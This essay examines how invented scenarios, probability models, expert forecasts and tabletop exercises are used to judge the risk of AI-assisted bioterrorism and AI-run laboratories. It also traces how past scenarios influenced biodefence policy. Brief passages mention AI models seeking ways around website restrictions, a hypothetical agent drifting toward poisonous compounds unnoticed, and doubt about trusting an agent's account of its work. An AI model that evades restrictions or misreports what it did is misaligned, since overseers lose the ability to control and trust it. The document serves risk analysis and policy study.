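A general-purpose agent can help with many steps in a pathway, so updating only one step for a new AI model can understate the risk. An agent that operates biological software, like those Lee and colleagues tested, may also write the instructions for the laboratory's robots and interpret a failed run. If a new model raises the probability of three of the five steps from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of harm goes from 0.03 to about 0.09. An analyst who updated only the design step would get 0.04.

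Steps can also be linked because the same person has to get through all of them. Imagine that half of all attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 chance at each of five steps, while the other half are unskilled and have a 0.1 chance. On average, attackers have a 0.5 chance at any given step, so careless multiplication gives 0.03 again. The correct figure is

(0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.30

which is more than nine times as high. Almost all the successes come from the skilled half. This is why the formula uses conditional probabilities: an attacker who has completed the first step is probably one of the skilled ones, and so has a better than even chance at the second. An expert who estimates each step separately, thinking about a typical attacker every time, will miss this.

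### Adding the other routes

One case follows one pathway, but the same harm could happen in other ways. The technician could also fall ill because of a mislabelled container or a ventilation fault. For two pathways,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where the last term avoids counting the same event twice. Ten independent pathways with a probability of 0.03 each give a total of about 0.26. A low figure for one story is therefore little comfort if there are many others like it, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all.

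A single case therefore can't provide an estimate of total risk. It is fairer to compare two cases that lead to the same harm, or the same case with and without a safeguard, because some of the errors will then affect both figures.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a fuller attempt, using a model with six parameters to calculate the risk of bioterrorism. It estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent if AI gave substantial help to people without expert training. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the calculation, in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run, gave similar median estimates, but with a great deal of uncertainty.

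If each of the six parameters could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer could in principle be 64 times too high or too low. It would be reasonable to use a model like this to find which parameter matters most, and then spend research money on measuring it.

### The trouble with multiplying ratings

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of probabilities. This is a grid with likelihood ratings along one side and severity ratings along the other, and the two ratings are often multiplied to get a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that terrorism analysts, construction managers and climate researchers used such grids, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions.

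Cox showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. A laboratory might score likelihood as 1 if the yearly probability is below 1 percent, 2 if it is between 1 and 10 percent, and 3 above that. It might score losses as 1 below $1 million, 2 between $1 million and $10 million, and 3 above that.

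| Event | Yearly probability | Loss | Product of scores | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic release | 0.9% (score 1) | $90 million (score 3) | 3 | $810,000 |
| Damaged instruments | 2% (score 2) | $2 million (score 2) | 4 | $40,000 |

The matrix ranks the damaged instruments above the toxic release, although the release has about 20 times the expected loss. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when more severe events tend to be less likely. The risks of AI-run laboratories probably follow this pattern, with many small mishaps and perhaps, very rarely, a disaster.

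Multiplying the scores makes things worse because they are ordinal. They rank the categories but don't measure the distance between them, so a severity of 3 does not mean three times as severe as a 1. If the laboratory relabelled its top category of loss as 5 instead of 3, the toxic release would score 5 and rank above the instruments, even though neither event had changed.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes that analysts should replace ordinal scales with real quantities and probability distributions. This would make the arithmetic valid, but for AI-run laboratories the quantities would mostly be guesses. A wide distribution would at least show the uncertainty, which a score of 4 does not.

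The objection applies to any scheme that combines ratings, including the Global Risk Index, but how much it matters depends on how people use the result. Zakaria presented the index as a way to choose which tools to examine more closely. If the method wrongly labels a tool amber, a reviewer may still catch the error. If an official used the scores to divide a budget, there would be no further review to catch it.

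### Attackers who change their plans

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed a large probability model meant to make the assessment of bioterrorism risk more rigorous. The model represented attacks as a long series of branching steps and ranked 28 biological agents by risk. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the model in its existing form.

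One of the committee's main criticisms was that the model treated terrorists' choices like component failures in a machine. Experts estimated the probability that attackers would choose a given agent or target, and the model held that probability fixed, even though attackers might study the defences and look for gaps. The committee wanted the department to use models of intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own goals. It also wanted the model to be simpler.

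The estimated benefit of a safeguard can depend on how attackers choose their route. Suppose an attacker can get a dangerous experiment into a cloud laboratory by posing as a customer, which works 20 percent of the time, or by hacking, which works 15 percent of the time. If half of attackers try each route, their average success rate is 17.5 percent. The laboratory then improves its customer checks, and posing as a customer now works only 2 percent of the time. If attackers still split evenly, their success rate falls to 8.5 percent and the checks seem to have halved the risk. If attackers always choose the easier route, their success rate falls only from 20 to 15 percent.

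Real attackers probably lie between these extremes. They may not know which route is easier, and may prefer a method they already understand. An analyst could reasonably calculate both figures and treat them as a range.

The criticism applies less to accidents, because nobody in an accident responds to a new labelling rule by looking for another way to cause harm. Fixed probabilities therefore suit the weedkiller story, which is an accident, better than a story about terrorists. However, AI agents can adapt to restrictions even when nobody intends harm, as Anthropic's models did when they looked for ways around restrictions on real websites.

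### Why people score cases anyway

Numbers at least make it harder to hide a disagreement. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

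Scoring each step can also reveal disagreements that an overall rating such as "moderate" would hide. Suppose two specialists both put a 9 percent chance on an agent drifting toward poisonous compounds without anybody noticing. One thinks that agents will rarely drift (10 percent) but that staff would almost always miss it (90 percent). The other swaps the two probabilities. The laboratory could run the agent on a harmless task to see how often it drifts, and check how often anyone opens the weekend logs to estimate how often staff would miss it.

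This defence works best when analysts publish their separate estimates and reasons, because an average alone hides the disagreement. It supports scoring only as a way to organise a discussion, and many users want much more than that from a score.

### Asking experts for the probability

The third approach is to skip the steps and ask people to estimate the outcome. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

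The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 percent a year. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median rose to 1.5 percent. Each of these conditions is a very short hypothetical case, with one premise and no pathway.

Most of the experts did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that they already had. The median fell back to 0.4 percent if governments required companies to screen DNA orders and developers kept leading models proprietary and better protected against misuse, so the experts thought these safeguards could undo most of the increase.

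The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent probably reflects more than that test result. An expert who imagines a model passing a hard virology test is likely to imagine better models in general, cheaper access and perhaps more automation as well.

The figures are close to those in Righetti's pathway model, where the risk rises about sevenfold rather than fivefold. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two studies define the event differently, and the Forecasting Research Institute was involved in both. Forecasters may also know the published estimates and stay near them.

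Nobody can tell from one year's outcome which of these forecasts was more accurate. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, forecasts of 0.3 percent and 1.5 percent will both look sensible. Forecasters would need centuries of comparable years to find out which was closer.

The institute therefore also asked forecasters to predict a result that researchers could measure soon, namely how much language models would help participants in the randomised trial of 153 novices. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, had contacted the institute in August 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that the generalists predicted more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason to include generalists in a panel, though predicting a laboratory trial well does not prove that someone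 can predict an epidemic.

After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. In the earlier studies that Karger and Tetlock described to the National Academies, months of discussion changed few minds, so a shared measurement may be more persuasive than a long discussion. But these forecasters saw one another's estimates at the same time as the results, and people often move toward a group's average even when they have learned nothing.

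The forecasters also considered what they would think if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the outbreak risk. One way to explain the gap is to suppose that a share r of the risk comes from people like the trial's participants, and that the rest stays the same. The total risk would then change by a factor of

(1 − r) + 5r = 1 + 4r

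which equals 2 when r is a quarter. On this reading, the forecasters thought that three quarters of the danger came from people who were already more capable than the novices. They may instead have doubted that success at harmless tasks in a well-equipped laboratory would carry over to a real attack. The two explanations call for different research, since the first makes trials with trained biologists more urgent and the second calls for better stand-in tests.

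## What is learned when experts play a case out?

Forecasters respond to an invented case with a number, while players in a tabletop exercise have to decide what to do. Three exercises cover topics close to AI-run laboratories, but such a laboratory does not appear to be central to the scenario in any of them.

### Three exercises and a missing laboratory

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes how 14 senior people from government, industry and research discussed a fictional pandemic in three stages. The first stage is set on July 15, 2026, when 13 countries have about 55,000 cases of a virus that looks engineered. Four weeks later, investigators trace it to a well-funded extremist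 group that includes trained virologists. The group used AI design tools and posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy equipment and materials. By August 2027, the virus has infected about 857 million people and killed 60 million. The participants then join an imaginary commission that has to recommend ways to prevent a repeat.

Automated laboratories came up only in discussion. Several participants imagined a near future in which a user describes a goal to a language model, which then directs design tools and robotic laboratories with little human help. This describes an integrated system well, but no participant had to make a decision about one.

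RAND's Viral Uplift series was much larger. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND's summary of the scenario mentions no automated laboratory.

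*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format through another scenario in the series, about a cyberattack. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. A facilitator playing the president's national security adviser presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and asks what the president should do. In the second half, the crisis changes in ways RAND wrote beforehand, usually for the worse.

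The third exercise dealt most closely with laboratory equipment, but least with AI. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran it over two days in May 2023 with the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (BIO-ISAC), which shares warnings about digital threats to biotechnology. *Going Viral* (Ratcliff, Sage and colleagues, 2023) describes the story, in which a company releases a vaccine during an outbreak. Rumours spread that the vaccine is harmful, and leaked documents seem to confirm them. Hackers turn out to have altered the company's records. The story includes networked laboratory instruments, but no AI design model or automated laboratory.

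| | Munich, 2025 | RAND Viral Uplift, published 2026 | APL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14, in one session | 119, in ten sessions | Several dozen, in parallel groups |
| Event | Deliberate release of an engineered virus | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus | Cyberattack on a vaccine company |
| Automated laboratory | In discussion only | Not in the published summary | None |
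| Main observation | Most support for controlling who can use powerful design tools | Advice depended on prior views about AI | Nobody knew which agency was in charge |

An exercise can therefore have AI and biology in its title but barely address the integration of AI with automated laboratories. None of these reports describes a group deciding who should stop a cloud laboratory's machines, or whether to trust an AI agent's account of what it had made.

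### What the organisers decide and what the players reveal

The Munich scenario begins with people already ill. The organisers had decided that the extremists would succeed, so participants never had to judge whether they would. The exercise therefore can't be evidence about the chance of success.

The death toll is also mostly an assumption. Severance and colleagues publish the numbers behind their epidemic model and their sources. They took the speed of spread from outbreaks of a natural virus, and the effect of measures such as masks from COVID-19. But the scenario delays any vaccine until day 400 and sets the share of infected people who become critically ill at 10 percent. Only the critically ill can die in the model. With the same number of infections, a share of 1 percent would have reduced deaths from 60 million to about 8.6 million, and the exercise in Munich did not show which share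 was more realistic.

An organiser can test a premise instead of assuming it. RAND (2024) compared attack plans written with and without a language model, which could have shown either that the model helped or that it did not. In the Munich exercise, the attackers' success was assumed from the start.

The APL exercise is informative because the organisers don't control what participants find confusing. Participants could not work out which agency was responsible for the security of laboratory instruments, or who should check whether the leaked documents were genuine. Some organisations could not legally help until someone had established that the attack came from abroad. Many participants worked in the fields concerned, so their confusion is reasonable evidence of a real gap. The same gap probably exists for cloud laboratories, where the customer, the AI company and the laboratory may be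 in different places and answer to different authorities.

APL also planted a false clue. Partway through the story, BIO-ISAC announces a security flaw in a model of DNA sequencer that the vaccine company uses. No evidence links the flaw to the vaccine, but nearly every group gave it too much weight, and many people wanted to stop vaccinations immediately. One participant pointed out that nobody had shown the company's own sequencer to be compromised. Because the organisers knew the right answer, they could see that the groups had made a mistake, which is seldom possible in a discussion of policy options.

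Even so, the mistake may be more common in an exercise than in real life. People who know that someone wrote the story reasonably expect each new fact to matter, since most writers leave out irrelevant details. One of the moderators' prepared questions was also what had tipped the US Food and Drug Administration into pausing the vaccine, and most groups named the flaw. The question assumed a tipping point, which may have encouraged them to look for one.

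Participants' opinions need similarly careful interpretation. The Munich participants rated six ways to prevent the misuse of AI design tools. They liked managed access, which requires users to show a legitimate purpose to use the most powerful tools. They disagreed sharply about punishments, and mostly rejected controls on the tools' training data because so much biological data is already public. But the proposal covered only data that is still private or does not yet exist, and Severance and colleagues acknowledge that the group hardly discussed such data. The low rating is therefore weak evidence against the proposal.

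None of the 14 influential participants in Munich favoured waiting to see how the risks developed. This does reflect their views, but they had just spent the session on a scenario in which 60 million people died. The finding would be stronger evidence if a second group had given the same answer after a scenario in which the attackers failed.

### Is the Munich scenario plausible?

The Munich report's first finding is that its fictional pandemic is plausible, and that experts find it deeply concerning and worth acting on soon. O'Prey and Teran's online summary of the report presents the near-term plausibility of such misuse as the key takeaway. Because the organisers gave participants the scenario, the finding needs support from evidence outside the exercise.

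The report's main evidence is that participants "affirmed" that the threat was realistic. They also said the exercise had demonstrated technically feasible ways to engineer a dangerous virus with existing and emerging tools. An invented story cannot demonstrate this, but people who know the tools can judge whether the story fits what they know. Some of the 14 participants were qualified to judge this, including the director of a German military microbiology institute and two people from the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. Others specialized in diplomacy, counterterrorism or public policy. The report gives no individual estimates, so readers can't tell whether the people who knew most about viruses were more or less worried than the rest.

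The historical support is mixed. Participants compared the fictional group with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al Qaeda, both of which tried to develop biological weapons. These cases show that capable groups have had the motive, but both groups failed. The report attributes such failures mainly to a lack of scientific expertise or to arrests. Participants thought that AI could overcome the lack of expertise, and this claim needed testing.

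The foreword cites one piece of evidence from outside the exercise, which is that Anthropic had found its latest language model could help someone with a basic technical background to develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This finding concerns novices, whereas the fictional group had trained virologists and relied on specialised design tools.

Participants broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could currently make such a virus. Some argued that materials, equipment and tacit knowledge would remain obstacles whatever AI could do. Several described the event as one that security professionals take seriously despite an "assumed low probability". A reader who sees only the summary might not realise that participants thought the scenario was plausible but very unlikely.

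The finding has some value as expert opinion, because informed people had the chance to find a decisive reason to dismiss the story and did not. But they gave their opinion after imagining the event in detail, which can make it seem more likely, as John Carroll's election experiment suggests. If the organisers had asked for private estimates before telling the story, they could have compared them with the opinions given afterwards.

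### What had happened by July 2026

The Munich story's opening date has now passed, so its premises can be compared with events. A fair test is whether a group like the fictional one could have done what the story required. The absence of a pandemic in July 2026 does not count against the story, because the organisers chose the date as a setting, not as a forecast.

On August 6, 2026, three weeks after the fictional outbreak, the BBC report *Artificial Intelligence used to design brand new viruses* (Gallagher, 2026) described 16 working viruses whose entire genomes AI had designed. They infect bacteria and pose no threat to people. Kovac notes in the Scientific American article *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that the technique could lead to treatments for infections that resist antibiotics. The announcement makes the story's AI design tools easier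 to believe, but it is not direct evidence about a virus that infects people, where the human immune system and the course of the disease also matter.

The fictional group needed less originality than this because it altered an existing virus. Kaelber, who studies AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses move between species, thinks that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in harmful ways (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). He does not think that the tools can invent a virus from nothing, or let anyone make one without access to the biological supply chain. By his account, it was sensible of the organisers to give the group an existing virus to start from and a front company to buy supplies.

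Kaelber is only one specialist, and he names two biologists who have designed viruses and think the danger is much smaller. Brent and McKelvey would probably find the story easier to believe than he does, because they question how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Experts were therefore still divided in late 2026, although they were now arguing about tools that existed.

Kaelber also cites five cases that Anthropic had recently disclosed, in which people concealed their countries while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests are some evidence of intent, but they do not show that anyone had the skill or equipment to continue. In September, Guerra (2026) wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that there was still time to build defences before such weapons became "demonstrably effective".

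The Munich story's weakest premise concerns what happens between design and release. The group's virus has several new properties at once, works in people and spreads around the world, but the published story starts after the work is finished and doesn't explain how the group found out that its design worked. An automated laboratory could have helped at this stage by testing many versions and returning the failures to the design tools. If the story had included one, participants would have had to consider whether current laboratories could do this, which most of the operators and biosecurity experts interviewed for the laboratory security tiers doubted.

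### Would another group reach the same conclusions?

The Munich organisers ran their scenario once, with one group of fourteen people. Another group might have ranked the policy options differently, and one session is not enough to tell how much the rankings would vary.

RAND ran its scenarios more than once, which is considerably better than running them only once. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran the cyberattack scenario four times with very different groups. The first included ten senior analysts, while the fourth was made up entirely of current and former government officials and their staff. In all four sessions, participants wanted to know who was responsible for the attack and whether more attacks would follow. Only two groups discussed how the public would react.

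This suggests that some concerns don't depend much on who takes part. But the scenario didn't reveal the attacker's identity in its first half, so any group would probably have asked about it. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the response options between sessions, so differences between groups could be due to the participants, the changes or chance.

Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* argues that repeating a war game can show which outcomes are more likely within it, but that if the game omits something essential, every repetition will have the same bias. In the Viral Uplift sessions, ten groups considered a virus that was already spreading, and understandably the top priority was better surveillance for outbreaks. If the story had begun a month earlier with an odd set of instructions at a cloud laboratory, the groups might have asked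 for better experiment logs.

Repetition also provides less information than the number of participants suggests, because people in the same session influence one another. Survey statisticians adjust for this with

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the average group size, and ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' answers to 1 for identical. With 119 people in ten groups and a ρ of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the effective sample is about 28. This matters if someone wants to know what share of officials would restrict AI models. It matters much less for a list of overlooked problems, where one person with a good point is enough.

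Whoever chooses the participants can also shape the result without intending to. Shenk and colleagues found that recommendations depended on whether people saw AI as a "game changer" for biological threats or as only strengthening existing ones, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers. In another RAND scenario, about a race to build artificial general intelligence, participants who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Inviting mostly people who hold one of these views would tend to produce the recommendations that view favors. RAND usefully reported this dependence instead of an average.

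A better test is to change one fact and keep the rest of the story the same. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on a war game that did this with 580 players. Groups played versions of a crisis that differed in whether each side's nuclear command systems were vulnerable to cyberattack. Fear of being vulnerable did not push players toward using nuclear weapons first, but confidence in a cyberattack against the enemy encouraged more aggressive plans. An exercise about a cloud laboratory could vary whether a person or an AI agent had written the suspicious instructions. None of the three biology exercises varied a fact in this way.

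### Who controls the game

The people running a game can influence it as much as the players can. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the opposing side and sank much of the US fleet early on. The controllers put the ships back because thousands of people still had weeks of training to complete, but the result of the first battle then no longer counted.

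Downes-Martin (2012) warns in *Your boss players and sponsor the three witches of wargaming* that a game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor often try to influence the design, sometimes during play. He regards this as a conflict of interest that puts the results in doubt. In Munich, NTI's chief executive co-chaired the session and NTI's former president took part. Their involvement makes it harder to treat the findings as independent of NTI's existing views, though it does not show that anyone interfered.

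The recommendations also tend to include the organisers' own projects. Severance and colleagues call for more support for an international forum that NTI founded, though they state that the recommendations are theirs and not necessarily the participants'. Ratcliff and colleagues, some of whom belong to BIO-ISAC, recommend expanding it. In *Going Viral*, one group complained that the fictional BIO-ISAC might be exploiting the crisis to raise its profile.

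An earlier simulation, held alongside the 2024 Munich conference, shows the pattern more clearly. FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024) describes how 24 leaders, playing governments and international bodies, responded to an AI-engineered virus. In the story, a "Global Vaccine Library Consortium" uses AI to speed up work on a vaccine. The report then names a vaccine library as a promising approach, which it may well be, but the library succeeded in the story because the writers decided it would.

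*Wargame Pathologies*, a paper that grew out of discussions at the US Naval War College, offers a way to look for such problems. It divides a game into ten elements, including the scenario, the participants, the rules and the analysis, and considers how each could go wrong. For the vaccine library, the fault would lie in the analysis, where an assumption in the scenario was reported as a conclusion.

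### Why organisers run them anyway

The people who run these exercises mostly don't claim to predict anything. Girven, who works on the RAND series, describes its goal as preparedness. By his count, RAND had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the US government will probably deal with advanced AI mainly by responding to particular crises rather than by making policy in advance. If they are right, practising even for a crisis that never happens helps officials, because many crises require them to find the right people quickly and act on incomplete information.

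Exercises also help people from different fields understand each other. A counterterrorism official and a protein designer can easily go through an entire meeting without noticing that they mean different things by "AI model". The Munich group spent part of its first stage on what biological design tools are and how the fictional extremists might have used them. APL deliberately spread its specialists among the groups. Health officials found out how little they knew about cyberattacks, and one participant said, "This is too big a problem for me to solve."

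Playing a case out can also draw more attention to it than writing it down. A written case about a cloud laboratory might reach a minister's adviser, whereas the Munich exercise put a former US energy secretary, the head of a vaccine coalition and specialists from China in the same discussion. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about smallpox, is the usual example of how widely such attention can spread a scenario, and it spreads the scenario's assumptions as well as its insights.

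In 2017, a working group on *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* distinguished between whether a game is valid and whether it is useful. For a game to be valid, the sponsor's objectives must suit a game, people must play it as designed, and the report must be honest and complete. Its utility depends on what the sponsor and others do with the result, and the group noted that utility can be negative. A well-run exercise could therefore lead an official to spend money on the wrong safeguard.

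The benefits of rehearsal are easier to claim than to measure. Neither the Munich report nor the APL report describes testing participants before and after the exercise. APL could have run a second cyberattack exercise with the same groups six months later and measured how long they took to call the right agency.

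## Have invented cases changed policy?

Invented cases have influenced both governments and AI companies, but how much is often unclear. The usual evidence is that an official read or watched a story and a new measure followed. To show that the story caused the measure, a historian also needs a record that the official acted because of it and a reason to think the measure would not have been adopted anyway.

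### A novel and a stockpile

In October 1997, Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. At a retreat that year, a molecular biologist urged President Clinton to read the novel, and Clinton was soon urging others to read it, according to Crowley's review of the book *Germs*. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, cited in TIME, wrote that Clinton met scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 because he had read the novel. He then asked the experts to brief senior defence and health officials. That October, he signed a budget that gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about $51 million to stockpile drugs and vaccines for civilians.

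The novel's link to the April meeting is fairly well documented, but its link to the money is weaker. Clinton told the *New York Times* in January 1999 that real attacks had influenced him too, including the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo and the August 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The embassy bombings happened too late to explain the April meeting, but they may have made the stockpile easier to fund. Congress had also passed a law in 1996, a year before the novel came out, to train local emergency workers for chemical and biological attacks.

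The novel therefore probably affected the timing of the measures more than their direction. In May 1998, some Washington officials told the *Washington Post* they were surprised at how fast the president and his staff had moved.

MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) criticized the plans as an exaggerated response to a work of fiction and questioned whether public policy should be made this way. The criticism has some force, because specialists soon rejected the idea that a virus like Preston's could exist. But a stockpile of medical supplies is useful even if no such virus can exist. Its managers first prepared for the Y2K computer bug, which might have disrupted medical supply chains, and they sent supplies to New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they ordered 500 million respirator masks. The timing of that order suggests that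 the stockpile was useful as an institution but had not been well stocked.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Clinton came across Preston's novel more or less by chance, whereas the organisers of Dark Winter set out to influence officials. A biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a third institute ran the exercise in June 2001. Twelve prominent people, most of them former officials, played the president and other senior figures during a simulated smallpox attack, while more than a hundred observers watched. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared*, a history of preparations for health emergencies, that the organisers wanted to raise awareness among senior security experts and prompt them to act.

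In Lakoff's account, the designers also set up the exercise so that no decision open to the players could prevent disaster. They studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks and used the rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely rate. After watching a video of the exercise, the chairman of a congressional committee asked his staff how the players had finally controlled the outbreak, and learned that they hadn't.

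The rate of spread matters a great deal in such a story. If each patient infects R others and nothing slows the disease, then

cases in round n = first cases × Rⁿ

The designers assumed that each patient would infect about ten people. Later that year, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* that the figure was between 3.5 and 6. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases would produce 10,000 new cases in the second round of infection if each patient infects ten people, but 2,500 if each infects five.

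Another premise, that only 12 million doses of vaccine were available, was much closer to the truth. Real supplies were also short because the United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972. Officials could check the size of the stock without believing the rest of the story. The shortage was a reason to buy some vaccine, but anyone deciding how much to buy, or whether to vaccinate people before an attack, also had to consider how likely an attack was and how fast the disease would spread.

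In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million military personnel against smallpox and to offer the vaccine to a similar number of civilian health workers. Vice President Dick Cheney had seen tapes of the Dark Winter exercise and requested a briefing soon after September 11, according to Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine. But the magazine also reports that relatively few people had heard of the exercise before the attacks, and that most of those who had were not very alarmed, so the attacks seem to have made Dark Winter influential.

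Officials had other reasons to worry about smallpox. Government biodefence experts had agreed in 1999 that it was the main biological threat, and the CDC ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine in 2000. On October 3, 2001, the day before officials announced the first case from that autumn's anthrax letters, an association of state health officials asked Congress for a national plan for a smallpox release. The National Academies record that the CDC formed 20 smallpox teams shortly after the 2001 attacks. By the time Bush announced the vaccinations, his administration was preparing for war with Iraq, which it feared had kept stocks of the virus. Dark Winter may have strengthened the case for the vaccinations, but with so many other causes, they could easily have happened without it.

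It is easier to believe that invented cases had the narrower effect of prompting more exercises. John Hamre, who ran CSIS, told Congress that the country would need many more of them. The government later paid for a national programme of exercises, which RAND designed and ran for the CDC.

Fewer than 40,000 civilian health workers had accepted the smallpox vaccine by mid-2003. Many doubted that an attack was likely, and some who were vaccinated developed heart inflammation.

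### Did the scenarios distort spending?

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, thought invented cases had changed policy. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, a 2005 study for the US Army War College, he argued that officials and advocates had greatly exaggerated the danger. He said that scenario writers had given terrorists abilities no terrorist group had shown, and that the government had spent billions of dollars with very little analysis of what such groups could do. The failed attempts by Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda to develop biological weapons supported his view.

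Leitenberg was right that a scenario is a bad basis for estimating what terrorists can do. Dark Winter's designers assumed that the attackers had the virus and could spread it. It is harder to tell whether the scenarios caused the biodefence spending, since the anthrax letters killed five people and would have led to a large budget even without the exercises.

Defenders of the spending reply that much of it was useful whether or not terrorists attacked. Dark Winter's players lacked timely information about who was ill, and found that public health and security officials barely understood each other. Both problems would also hamper the response to a natural epidemic. In the 2022 mpox outbreak, the United States mainly used a newer smallpox vaccine that the government had helped develop for its stockpile.

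This is a good defence of the stockpile, but not of every measure. Vaccinating health workers in 2003 made sense mainly if a smallpox attack was fairly likely, whereas money spent on faster disease reporting would have been useful even if the whole scenario was wrong. An official reading an alarming case about an AI-run laboratory could likewise ask which proposed measures would still be worth having if the case's least certain premise were false.

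### Cases that teach a rule

Invented cases can also show reviewers how a rule applies. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) accompanied a policy on dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. An appendix describes hypothetical experiments and explains whether each needs extra review. Five would need the ordinary level of review and two a stricter one. Another full example and three short ones fall outside the policy.

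Most of the full examples describe a study and why a scientist would want to do it, then explain who has to assess it, against which criteria, and how the scientist could reduce the risk. None involves a malicious actor or a disaster. They are meant to help different committees reach the same decision about similar proposals.

The most useful examples are the borderline ones. In one, a researcher proposes two similar sets of experiments. Reviewers might apply the policy to the first because it could undermine an approved vaccine, but not to the second, which concerns drugs still in development. In another, a researcher is trying to make a safer vaccine but still has to refer the project, because the change might have the opposite effect. A committee that had read only the definitions could easily get either case wrong.

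Cases like these avoid the problem of probability that arises with threat scenarios. The policy covered results that a relevant expert would "reasonably" anticipate, which the guidance defines as those with more than a trivial likelihood. It excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. A scenario showing only that an experiment could go wrong was therefore not enough to bring the experiment under the policy.

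The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for responsible use of the life sciences includes illustrative cases. The framework is voluntary and has to serve governments, funders, laboratories and publishers in many countries, so its cases are more useful for prompting discussion than for settling whether a particular rule applies.

These cases were of little use to the operator of an AI-run laboratory. The American examples all concerned experiments on pathogens or pathogen surveillance, and the policy did not cover purely computational work. The guidance encouraged scientists to assess risky computer models voluntarily, including AI, but gave them no worked case. Nobody appears to have measured whether the appendix made committees more consistent. A researcher could give several committees the same proposals, with and without the examples, and compare their agreement using the kappa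 statistic, as is done for risk scores.

### What replaced the 2024 policy

The 2024 policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. Its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews proposals that might fall into this category. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions and people of concern.

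The new policy contains no worked cases, although it arguably needs them more than the old one did. Under the old policy, reviewers usually began by checking whether an agent was on a list. Under the new one, they judge the risk instead. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* makes a good argument for the change, which is that a list of 63 regulated agents and toxins won't cover a new one designed by an AI tool. But reviewers who can't look up the answer need another way to learn what the rule means.

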